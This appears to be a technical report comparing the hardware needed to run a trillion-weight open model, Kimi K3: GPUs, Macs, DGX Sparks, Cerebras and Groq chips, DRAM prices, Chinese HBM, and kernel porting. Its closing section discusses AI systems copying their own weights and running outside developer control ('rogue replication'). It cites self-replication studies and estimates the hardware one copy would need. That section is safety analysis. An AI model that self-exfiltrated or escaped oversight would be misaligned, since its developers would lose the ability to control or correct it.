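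### Experts in DRAM, the rest on a GPU

An ordinary server can hold more DRAM than any of these desktops, and it can use a GPU for the part of the model that needs the most bandwidth. The GPU holds attention and the always-on experts, because every token uses them. The other experts stay in DRAM, and the server's main processor runs the few that each token uses, so only small intermediate results cross the slow connection between the processor and the GPU.

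*KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works this way and recommends the approach mainly for a few simultaneous requests. According to a copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the program can run DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits with 14 gigabytes of GPU memory and 382 gigabytes of DRAM. It reads prompts at up to 255 tokens per second, or 287 if it uses fewer experts per token than the model normally uses.

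K3 is harder to divide because the part that every token uses takes up about 110 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the largest consumer graphics card. The experts take up another 1.45 terabytes. If the processor reads DRAM at 500 gigabytes per second, reading the 25 gigabytes of experts for each token takes 50 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 20 tokens per second however fast the GPU is.

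The measured speed is much lower. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports on a user who shrank K3 to roughly 2 bits per weight to fit it into a home server. These are the three K3 machines side by side, each with one user:

| | 16 DGX Sparks | Four Mac Studios | Server with DRAM and two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | about 2.3 | roughly 2 |
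| Memory | 2 TB | 2 TB | 768 GB of DRAM, 64 GB on the GPUs |
| Prompt tokens read per second | 610 to 680 | 238 | 50 to 70 |
| Tokens generated per second | 21 (short context) | 14.7 | about 4 |
| Power | 2 to 2.5 kW | about 1 kW | 1.15 kW for the GPUs alone, at full load |
| Price | a little over $100,000 | about $64,000 | about $25,000 for the DRAM alone |

The Macs' power figure is an estimate based on Geerling's machines, and the DRAM price comes from a commenter on Moonshot AI's forum, who put 1.5 terabytes at about $50,000. The home server takes about half an hour to read a 100,000-token prompt and another 20 minutes to write a 5,000-token answer.

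That commenter was replying to a plan to run K3 on a used server with 1.5 terabytes of older DDR4 memory for less than $10,000. Nobody had built the machine. According to another reply, a used 128-gigabyte DDR4 module costs $1,800, so the memory alone would cost more than $21,000.

The experts can also be kept in flash storage, which is much cheaper than DRAM. The developers of a program called WASTE wrote on Moonshot AI's forum that they had run K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. The laptop keeps the always-used weights in memory and reads about 17 gigabytes of experts from its internal drive for each token. With the experts stored at 3 bits per weight, it generates a token about every three seconds, so a 5,000-token answer would take more than four hours. Willison (2026) describes the same method being used to run Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory, and the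 397-billion-weight Qwen model on an iPhone, which generated 0.6 tokens per second.

Such speeds are useless for conversation and nearly useless for coding agents, but a single copy of a frontier-sized model can run on hardware that millions of people own.

### Air-cooled cards for a company's server room

Many companies already have server rooms, and several chipmakers sell accelerator cards that run in them with ordinary fans. Nvidia's L20, which it designed for the Chinese market, has 48 gigabytes of memory and is rated at 275 watts. kvcache-ai, the group that maintains KTransformers, tested a server with eight L20s on DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits. The model takes up about 670 gigabytes and the cards have only 384 in total, so some of the experts stay in DRAM. With eight simultaneous requests, the server generated about 88 tokens per second, or 11 per request.

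Three L20s could hold the part of K3 that every token uses. A company would need 33 L20s, in five servers, to hold the whole model without using DRAM.

The Dutch company Axelera is developing a newer chip, Titania, for the same kind of room. *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the chip will draw 400 watts and a complete server 6 kilowatts. Ordinary air-cooled racks supply 20 to 30 kilowatts, so each could power three to five of these servers. Axelera, which had only just announced the chip, says a server will perform like one with leading data-center GPUs. That claim is about speed, while the size of model a server can hold depends on its memory.

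A fan-cooled server with eight B300s can hold all of K3, and it also fits in a 20-kilowatt rack. Axelera's head of product, Manuel Botija, argues that companies can't own AI hardware today because a rack of GPUs costs at least $1 million and usually needs liquid cooling, but that is true only of full racks. Cheaper cards would mainly help companies that can't spend half a million dollars on a server or that need only a smaller model.

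### Chips with a model built in

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, avoids the memory problem by building the weights into the chip. The factory fixes each weight in the chip's circuit pattern, next to the circuit that multiplies by it. The chip needs no HBM or DRAM for the weights, and moving them takes almost no time or energy. A small amount of SRAM holds the KV cache and minor adjustments to the model.

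Taalas's first chip, from early 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. The chip is almost as large as a standard lithography machine can print. At that density, K3 would need about 350 chips, although a newer manufacturing process or fewer bits per weight would reduce that number.

The owner of a Taalas chip can't load another model because the weights are physical wiring. A new model requires new chips, even if Taalas can reuse most of the design and change only a few layers of metal. Hardwiring makes sense for a model that many customers will use unchanged for years, but developers replace frontier models within months. Any office could run a small model on such a chip, but nobody could use it to run a model they had just downloaded or stolen.

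### The memory shortage

Machines with a lot of DRAM became much more expensive in 2026. Memory makers earn more from HBM for AI data centers, so they produce less ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware reports that DRAM prices reached a 15-year high and memory's share of the cost of building an HP computer rose from 15–18 percent to about 35 percent in one quarter.

Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February, citing the memory shortage (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). In October, it added a version with 64 gigabytes of memory, half the original amount, according to Kampman (2026) in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. The new version starts at $4,999, which is $300 more than the original cost after the February increase.

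Apple raised the prices of existing laptops in June, in one case from $1,699 to $1,999 (Fortune, 2026). The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio was not for sale that summer. Apple announced a successor with the M5 Ultra chip in August but gave no price until late October (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). It starts at $22,299. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that the memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025.

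Four of the new 512GB machines, enough for K3 at its original precision, cost about $89,000. Two 256GB machines cost $701 less than one 512GB machine (Udinmwen, 2026), but K3 would need seven of the smaller ones. Macs have to connect directly to one another because no switches exist for these links, and Geerling could connect only four.

Data-center hardware is also getting more expensive, but apparently by less. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that the increases will begin in early 2027. Memory makes up a smaller part of a GPU server's price than of a desktop's, so the shortage has narrowed the price advantage of office machines. None of the new DRAM factories will reach volume production before late 2027. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the largest memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

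At $3 per GPU per hour, the $89,000 price of four Macs would rent eight B300s around the clock for five months. Buying an office machine makes more sense than renting for someone who needs a copy of the model under their own control and can accept slow answers.

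## The same model counted on every machine

Kimi K3 suits a side-by-side count because anyone can check the size of its files. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) puts them at 1.56 terabytes, and so does Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs. Dividing 1,560 gigabytes by the memory on each device and rounding up gives the least number of devices that can hold the weights:

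- 1,560 ÷ 288 = 5.4, so 6 B300, Rubin or TPU 8i chips
- 1,560 ÷ 144 = 10.8, so 11 Trainium3 chips
- 1,560 ÷ 128 = 12.2, so 13 DGX Spark desktops
- 1,560 ÷ 44 = 35.5, so 36 Cerebras wafers
- 1,560 ÷ 32 = 48.8, so 49 Inferentia2 chips
- 1,560 ÷ 0.5 = 3,120 Groq LP30 chips

Chieng used a rounder figure of 1,500 gigabytes, which would fit on 35 wafers, or on 3,000 LP30s in 12 racks. But the real files take up 24 gigabytes more than the 1,536 gigabytes of SRAM in 12 LPX racks, so Groq's chips need a thirteenth rack.

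### From the minimum to a working machine

None of these counts leaves much room for a KV cache, and most can't split the model evenly. Hyperstack explains that tensor parallelism has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168 numbers into equal parts. That only works with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. Six B300s could hold the weights but couldn't share them evenly, so operators use eight. Nine B200s could hold the weights, but Lambda uses 16. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s, although 20 could hold the files. Pipeline parallelism doesn't have this restriction, which is why Cerebras can plan for 59 wafers.

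In the table, M stands for measured or run, V for stated by a vendor, and C for calculated from published specifications. Cells are blank where there is no reliable public figure.

| Machine | Memory per device | Devices for weights alone | Devices in a deployment | Racks | Power | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (M) | less than 1 (C) | 14 kW (V) | 111, or 331 with speculative decoding (M) |
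| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 6 | | less than 1 (C) | 25 kW for 8 chips (C) | |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 6 | | less than 1 (C) | | |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 11 | | less than 1 (C) | | |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 13 | 16 (M) | none | 2 to 2.5 kW (M) | 21 with a short context (M) |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (M) | 2 (C) | 40 kW (C) | |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 36 | 59 (V) | 20 (C) | 2.5 to 2.7 MW (C) | 1,000 to more than 2,000 (V) |
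| Amazon Inferentia2 | 32 GB | 49 | | | | |
| Nvidia Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB | 3,120 | | 13 (C) | | |

The Rubin power figure is eight GPUs' share of the 227 kilowatts NVIDIA gives for a whole Vera Rubin rack at its highest power setting. The H100 figure assumes about 10 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server.

The deployment numbers are for one working copy, and a busy service needs more. The vLLM recipe for Moonshot AI's model lists eight GB300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the minimum, and several servers for real traffic. One published AMD setup for 48 simultaneous sessions uses one eight-GPU server for prefill and another for decode. It also reserves up to 2.4 terabytes of the prefill server's ordinary DRAM for cached text, which is more memory than the model's weights take up and is not included in a GPU count.

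Some of the blanks reflect missing software more than missing hardware. When K3's weights came out, Google Cloud published instructions for running the model on 16 Nvidia B200s or GB200s and said instructions for its own TPUs would follow. In September, TPU support for K3 was still only planned, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). Google had started with a smaller model, Qwen3.5 397B, to get its new serving software working.

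The Mac Studio is missing from the table because the test on four Macs used a shrunken copy of the model.

### How firm the speeds are

The B300 speeds were measured, but the higher one depends on what the model is writing. In vLLM's tests with speculative decoding, K3 produced about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and other predictable text, but only 2.6 on creative writing. Adding GPUs helps much less, as K3 reached 370 tokens per second with 16 GB300s, only 12 percent more than with eight B300s.

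Cerebras's numbers are less certain. Chieng gives the 59 wafers as an illustration and the speed as a general claim about models with trillions of weights. The closest measured case is Kimi K2.6, which has about a third as many weights and ran at 981 tokens per second on the older CS-3. VentureBeat (2026) reported that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud service and 23 times as fast as the median one. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, about twice the top of Chieng's range.

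For Groq's chips, the published measurements stop at the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, so the cell for K3 stays blank.

### Four bits or eight

A chip can store 4-bit weights even if it can't calculate with them, because it can convert each weight to a longer format just before multiplying. Hyperstack's H100s kept K3's experts at 4 bits in memory and did the arithmetic in 16 bits. Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6 the same way. Ironwood, Google's previous TPU, also can't do 4-bit arithmetic, while the TPU 8i can, according to Ibarra and colleagues. AWS lists K3's 4-bit format as one Trainium3 supports, although the chip is no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

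A lack of 4-bit arithmetic therefore usually affects a machine's speed and cost more than it affects the number of chips needed. On Qwen3.5 397B, Ibarra and colleagues found that Ironwood produced up to 50 percent more output per dollar than the B200 when both calculated at 8 bits. When Nvidia's GPUs switched to 4 bits, they produced more output per dollar than Ironwood, with some loss of quality.

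The LP30 could be an exception. ServeTheHome reports that it supports nothing below 8 bits, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the chip can unpack 4-bit weights as it runs. If it can't, the experts have to be in SRAM at 8 bits. Going by K3's published dimensions, the experts have about 2.72 trillion weights, which would take 2.81 terabytes at 8 bits with their scale factors. The remaining parts, still at 16 bits, add 0.11 terabytes. The same count on two machines then becomes:

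- 2,920 ÷ 288 = 10.1, so 11 B300s instead of 6
- 2,920 ÷ 0.5 = 5,840 LP30s, or 23 racks instead of 13

An operator with B300s would need two servers instead of one. The count of 13 Groq racks is therefore optimistic for the current chip. Nvidia's 4-bit format, planned for the LP35, has more scale factors than K3's format, so the model would take up about 1.65 terabytes. It would still fit in 13 racks if each had as much SRAM as today's racks.

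In the other direction, Rubin's 3-bit format would let K3 fit on four GPUs. Going from 3 to 8 bits therefore raises the number of 288-gigabyte GPUs from 4 to 11, less than a factor of three, while the choice between a B300 and an LP30 changes the number of chips by a factor of 520.

### What counts as one chip

Much of that factor comes from differences in what counts as a chip. A Cerebras wafer covers about 46,200 square millimeters, 54 times the area of the largest chip a standard lithography machine can print. Counting each as one chip makes Cerebras's machine look far smaller than it is.

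If Cerebras cut each wafer into its 84 printed fields, the 36 wafers needed for K3's weights would become 3,024 chips, almost as many as Groq's 3,120. The two companies use about the same amount of SRAM for K3, and the 87-fold difference in their chip counts comes almost entirely from Groq cutting its wafers into chips while Cerebras keeps each one whole.

Counting GPUs leaves out their memory chips. A B300 counts as one chip, but its package contains two large processor chips and eight stacks of HBM, each with 12 DRAM chips. Six B300s therefore use 576 memory chips to hold the model. Groq's and Cerebras's processors store the weights in use on the processor itself, so the processor count includes all the silicon that holds them.

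### Counting racks and kilowatts

Comparing racks and power avoids this problem and changes the ranking. For the weights alone, Cerebras's 36 wafers would fill 12 CS-4 racks, one fewer than Groq's chips need. Those 12 racks would draw 1.5 to 1.6 megawatts. Nvidia has not published the LP30's power draw, but More Than Moore mentions an analyst's unconfirmed figure of 600 watts per chip. At that rate, the chips in 13 full LPX racks would draw about 2 megawatts, roughly 30 percent more than the Cerebras racks, though Groq would need 87 times as many chips.

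Other pairs switch places:

- Inferentia2 needs more chips than Cerebras needs wafers, 49 against 36, but its chips fit in five servers instead of a dozen racks.
- Sixteen DGX Sparks are twice as many devices as eight B300s but draw about a sixth of the power.
- The 59 wafers in Chieng's layout would take up 30 racks as CS-3s and 20 as CS-4s. Their power would go the other way, from about 1.4 megawatts to about 2.6 by Xie and colleagues' estimates.

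Racks are an uneven measure too, because their power varies widely. An ordinary air-cooled rack supplies 20 to 30 kilowatts, while a Vera Rubin rack can draw 227. Kilowatts are the more useful comparison for a site limited by its electrical connection, and racks for one limited by floor space.

Older chips also do badly on power and rental price. Hyperstack's 32 H100s draw almost three times as much power as eight B300s. They rent for $64 an hour, at a discounted rate that the provider can withdraw, compared with about $24 for the B300s at SemiAnalysis's retail price. Hyperstack still had the H100s serving K3 with its full context of a million tokens eleven minutes after starting the software.

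### What the extra hardware buys

The working machines all have similar amounts of total memory. Sixteen DGX Sparks have about 2 terabytes, eight B300s have 2.3, and 32 H100s have 2.6, as do Cerebras's 59 wafers. The devices range from desktop computers to whole wafers, and the machines' power ranges from 2 kilowatts to more than 2 megawatts, but their total memory varies by less than a third. The totals are similar because each machine has to hold every weight, with some space left for its users' text.

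The machines differ in how fast they can read that memory. The Sparks have a combined bandwidth of about 4.4 terabytes per second, the B300s have about 64, and a single wafer in the CS-4 has 43,000. This affects how fast each machine can answer one user. The B300s use about six times as much power as the Sparks and generate 331 tokens per second instead of 21, about 16 times as many, with speculative decoding on both. The wafers use 180 to 190 times as much power as the B300s and, by Cerebras's figures, answer three to six times as fast.

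That comparison puts the wafers at a disadvantage because it assumes a single user. The 59-wafer layout can hold about 190 requests of 256,000 tokens each, which at full capacity works out to about 14 kilowatts per request. A B300 server running nine coding sessions uses about 1.6 kilowatts per session and gives each user 57 tokens per second. If the wafers still generated 1,000 tokens per second for each user at full capacity, each user would get at least 17 times the speed for about nine times the power.

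Nobody has published a test of K3 under those conditions, and the wafers would also have to process the prompts, which they do inefficiently. A GPU server can probably handle more than nine sessions with LMSYS's cache arrangement. Nvidia's own curves for its combined system suggest that speed reduces efficiency. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), moving more work from Rubin GPUs to LP30s raises one user's speed by up to five times but lowers total output per watt. GPUs remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

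## Does a wider choice of chips mean more places to run a frontier model

A building can run a large model if at least one suitable machine fits in it and somebody can obtain that machine, pay for it and make the model work on it. The possible places are therefore all those that suit GPUs, TPUs, Cerebras's wafers or any other suitable machine. Adding another machine can't make this list shorter. Running Kimi K3 on Cerebras's CS-4 takes about 2.5 megawatts, but a server room with 14 kilowatts to spare can still run K3 on eight B300s.

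A machine with a very large footprint also adds few places. Any site with enough power and cooling for 59 wafers has enough for eight GPUs. The wafers add places only if GPUs are unavailable for some other reason, such as a memory shortage or an export ban.

The list can still shrink if chipmakers replace small machines with bigger ones. AMD is moving from eight-GPU servers to a rack of 72, and Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin server draws almost twice as much power as the B300 version.

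Manufacturing capacity can also move to chips that their makers keep in their own data centers. TSMC and the three companies that make nearly all HBM have limited capacity, so a TPU that Google keeps for itself uses capacity that could have produced a GPU for anyone to buy. Finally, developers could design a model so closely around one machine that it runs badly on all others.

### More sellers, but many of the same buyers

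AMD is the clearest example of a wider choice of chips adding places to run a frontier model. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as customers for its Helios racks, along with smaller cloud companies such as Vultr, TensorWave and Cirrascale. Server makers including Lenovo, HPE and Supermicro will sell the systems, so a buyer who can't get Nvidia's GPUs can buy AMD's from the same server company.

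Google and Amazon used to only rent out their chips, but have started or promised to sell some. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, which Chen and colleagues list among the accelerators in the InferenceX benchmark.

Most of the new supply may still go to a few companies. AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its GPUs, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. If a Helios rack draws as much power as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, 2 gigawatts is enough for about 8,800 racks. One such order can take a large part of a new supplier's output. It also frees up some Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic would otherwise have bought, so smaller buyers may benefit without buying from AMD.

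### SRAM machines need no HBM, but they do need DRAM

The weights of Kimi K3 fill 44 stacks of HBM at 36 gigabytes each. Groq's and Cerebras's machines don't use HBM, so both companies can increase production even when it is sold out.

They do use ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce. If each of the 59 Cerebras systems in Chieng's layout came with a 6-terabyte server, the installation would have 354 terabytes of DRAM, mostly for storing KV caches. Thirteen LPX racks with 12 terabytes each would have 156 terabytes. An operator could manage with less, but would then have to recompute the KV caches for more text. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes a shortage severe enough that American companies are considering buying DRAM from Chinese makers.

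SRAM machines also need far more processor silicon. Holding K3's weights takes 36 whole Cerebras wafers, while GPUs need only a small part of one wafer for their processors, plus the HBM. SRAM machines make sense for a company that can get wafers more easily than HBM.

### What China does without enough HBM

China is a good test of whether a lack of HBM leads to SRAM machines, because US rules restrict shipments of foreign HBM to the country. The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, Huawei's Ascend 950, is still an HBM machine. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a version called the 950PR with 128 gibibytes (about 137 gigabytes) of HBM.

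By the usual division, K3 would need 12 of these chips, or 16 if tensor parallelism has to split the model evenly. Each chip has two processor dies. Even if the dies are as large as lithography allows and half of them are faulty, one wafer would yield enough working dies for 12 chips. Cerebras's approach would take 36 wafers for the same model, so using a little HBM saves many wafers. This matters in China, where export controls limit access to both HBM and advanced chip manufacturing.

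Where Huawei gets this memory is unclear. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't say where it comes from, and that no Chinese memory maker produces HBM in volume yet. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, has begun limited production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026), only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with roughly 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to make about two to three and a half times as many parts as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. Some banned HBM also gets past the export controls, as Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports.

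Only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so it sorts both and sells weaker memory with weaker processors. Shan and Patel note that Nvidia sorts only the processors. Sorting both gets more usable chips out of a limited supply, but the memory per chip varies, and so does the number of chips a model needs.

Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking many of them. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a system that joins up to 8,192 chips. The version Huawei planned to show in October had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, or 64 per cabinet. If each chip has as much memory as the one Shan and Patel tested, a cabinet has about 8.8 terabytes, more than five times the size of K3's weights. The quoted network delay is as low as 3 microseconds. With that delay, K3's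 roughly 190 exchanges per token would add about 0.6 milliseconds, so the network shouldn't be the main limit on speed.

### DeepSeek on Ascend chips

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek already serves users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. In December, it published figures from two hours of this service for V4.1 Flash, one of its lighter models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports an average request of about 98,000 input tokens, a median wait of 277 milliseconds before the answer started, and about 138 tokens per second for each answer. The wait was short because most of the input came from the cache. The output speed is more than twice the 60 tokens per second of the most popular coding tools.

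Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster using another version of the Ascend 950. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

The HBM controls therefore seem to limit how many copies of a model China can run, and at what cost, more than whether it can run one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chips have run models successfully but still struggle with training. This means a country can have many places to run a frontier model even if it has few where it can train one.

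Huawei's chips are also becoming available to foreign customers. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that overseas customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since November 30. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a cluster for foreign customers opened earlier that month in a city on China's southern coast and cost about $150 million. Because that cluster is in China, it gives foreign customers more access without adding a place to run models in their own countries.

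### Fast machines have few owners

Running a large model on SRAM machines requires cooling and megawatts of power. Few companies can supply these, so most others can use the machines only by paying for tokens.

The makers also sell these machines as additions to GPUs, so a site that buys them often has GPUs that can run the model without them. Shan and colleagues compare AMD's deal with Cerebras to Nvidia's with Groq.

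None of this removes a place where the model could run before, but fewer places are practical if a model has to run fast to be useful. Suppose a future model usually writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At the 15 tokens per second that the 16 DGX Sparks reached in coding work, the user would wait almost an hour, so hardly anyone would use the model there even though it fits. The wait would be about two and a half minutes on a B300 server at 331 tokens per second, and 50 seconds on wafers at 1,000 tokens per second.

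Developers have reasons not to go that far. They rent computing power from several suppliers and want their models to run on all of it. Anthropic uses Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips and will soon add AMD's, so a model that ran well on only one of them would leave much of its capacity idle. Companies that publish their weights also want as many people as possible to use their models.

### What has to be rewritten

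The weights are files of numbers that are fairly easy to move to another kind of chip, though an operator may have to convert them to a different number format and divide them among a different number of chips. Most of the work is in adapting the code that uses them.

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler can translate it for many chips. The compiled code is often slow, so programmers write separate kernels for each kind of chip to run the parts that take the most time. A kernel for Nvidia's GPUs may need a certain amount of on-chip memory, or instructions that other chips don't have.

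The first column of code below follows the list of programming languages in *MaxKernel* (2026), except for AMD, Groq and Cerebras:

| Machine | How programmers control it | Main work when a model arrives from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA or Triton | Kernels for attention and experts, tuned for each generation |
| AMD GPUs | HIP or Triton | New or retuned kernels, and code for exchanges between GPUs |
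| Google TPUs | JAX with Pallas | Kernels rewritten for a few large matrix units |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) | Kernels rewritten in NKI |
| Groq's chips | A compiler that schedules everything | A new schedule for every chip and link |
| Cerebras wafers | Layers assigned to wafers and cores | A new layout for the layers and caches, plus code for the cores |

The standard compiler for TPUs is XLA. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) explains that a kernel written in Pallas bypasses most of XLA. The two compilation routes join again just before they produce machine code. In Pallas, the programmer decides when data moves between the different memories, which gives more control but also more ways to make mistakes.

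Trainium's compiler works best when data sizes and the order of steps are fixed in advance, according to *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*. Programmers who need finer control have to use NKI, which Amazon released only in 2024. Much less example code exists for NKI than for Nvidia's GPUs, which also makes NKI harder for AI models to write.

Porting can be hard even between one company's own chips. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's MI455X uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD needs separate kernels for each and has to test both. Nvidia's Rubin is much more like its predecessor. Chips with entirely new instruction sets face the biggest delay. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the need for handwritten kernels delays their arrival on the market.

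A port can also work for some uses and fail for others. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X ran Kimi K3 with short texts on the day of the model's release. But in the first week, the kernels failed so badly in coding agents' long sessions that the standard software was unusable for them. Older chips can remain useful after new ones arrive. Nvidia's H200 could still serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a cost close to that of the B200.

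Some of this work can be reused across chips. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, writes kernels in terms of small blocks of numbers called tiles, and uses separate code to map the tiles onto each kind of chip. It first supported Nvidia's GPUs, then added Apple's and AMD's. The AMD version of one attention kernel took about 500 lines of code and outperformed AMD's own kernel on average.

### Three faults in Claude

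A model can run on a new chip and still give slightly wrong answers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults, which it explained in a report that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
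- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some of the text. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in Google's XLA compiler affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was in the code that quickly picks out the most likely next tokens.

Two of the three faults occurred only on TPUs. The faults were hard to find because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on September 17.

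Anthropic says it has strict standards to ensure that its models behave the same on all three platforms. It therefore has to check each change on every platform and in every configuration. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered publicly whether the choice of hardware was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. Anthropic evidently thinks it is, because it has since decided to add AMD's GPUs.

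The faults show how hard porting is for a company that promises consistent quality to millions of people. They are weaker evidence that porting limits where a model can run, because Claude kept running on the TPUs throughout and most requests were unaffected. A group that wants one working copy might accept an occasional odd word, or never notice it.

### How quickly AI can do the porting

AI models now write much of this code, and some ports that took months may soon take days. According to Shan and colleagues, Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude to get the company's serving software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. That was a first working version. Large-scale use won't begin until 2027, although that date also depends on when AMD can deliver the racks.

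Chipmakers are building the same approach into their products. AWS's *Stop hand-tuning kernels* (2026) introduced tools that help coding agents write and correct NKI kernels, aiming to let a programmer who knows another chip learn Trainium "in days instead of months". AMD (2026) released tools that help agents install and serve models on its chips, and a system that tunes them automatically. These are the sellers' goals, but users report similar gains. According to maderix's *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, Meta's KernelEvolve shortened kernel development from weeks to hours and also works on Meta's in-house chips.

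Research systems cover more and more kinds of hardware. *KForge* (2026) uses one agent to write kernels and another to analyze their speed, and produced working code for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips. On Nvidia's B200, it ran a small OpenAI model faster than Nvidia's serving software. *MaxKernel* made TPU programs in a standard test 1.62 times as fast on average.

A broader test had less encouraging results. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing kernels in Triton, a language that compilers can translate for several brands of chip. The cross-platform part covered 110 common operations and six kinds of hardware, including chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. A kernel counted as correct only if it gave the right results for many combinations of data sizes and formats.

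One specialized agent, AutoKernel, got 87 percent of the operations right on Nvidia's GPUs but only 25 percent on Iluvatar's. Work on the other platforms could also take about twice as many tokens and twice as long. Success on Nvidia's hardware is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do on other chips.

The type of kernel mattered too. On Nvidia's GPUs, the most accurate system, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 92 percent of the common operations but only 68 percent of a set taken from vLLM. The vLLM kernels are more relevant here because they handle tasks such as attention and the KV cache. Across all the sets, Claude Code's correct kernels averaged 78 percent of the speed of the existing ones.

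These results probably understate what agents can do now, because each task had a 30-minute limit and Opus 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The specialized agents used about 5 million tokens per correct kernel, and the whole study cost about $20,000, which is modest for a company.

Agents still need the chips themselves to test their code. Shan and colleagues report that this is a growing problem at AMD, where one engineer may run dozens of agents that each need GPUs. Even thousands more GPUs would leave AMD with less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have. Porting a model to a rare machine therefore depends on access to that machine, which is hardest to get when the chips stay in their makers' buildings.

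Once someone has written and published the software to run a model on a chip, others can reuse it. DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips under a license that lets anyone use it. The same program also supports Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Chen and colleagues say software used to be a huge challenge on Trainium but no longer is.

### Where could an AI that copied itself run?

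Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control and keep running there. The reassuring reply is that few places outside large data centers have the equipment to run a frontier model.

The evaluation group METR examined this danger, which it called rogue replication, in a 2024 post and found no decisive barrier that would keep such copies from reaching large numbers. Models and hardware have changed since then. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested open models with 27 to 122 billion weights and reported that they needed only one or two data-center GPUs, which rent for $1 to $8 an hour in total. These models are much smaller than the largest ones, so the results don't show what a frontier model would need.

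Kimi K3 is a better guide because Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, though Anthropic hasn't published either Claude model's size. Even a model with 10 trillion weights would take up only about 5.3 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so one copy would fit on three servers with eight B300s each and wouldn't need a large data center.

Such hardware is common. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs over four years, most with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. But many of these GPUs are in the large data centers that the argument is about, and their owners presumably keep most of them busy, so the total doesn't show how many an AI could get to use.

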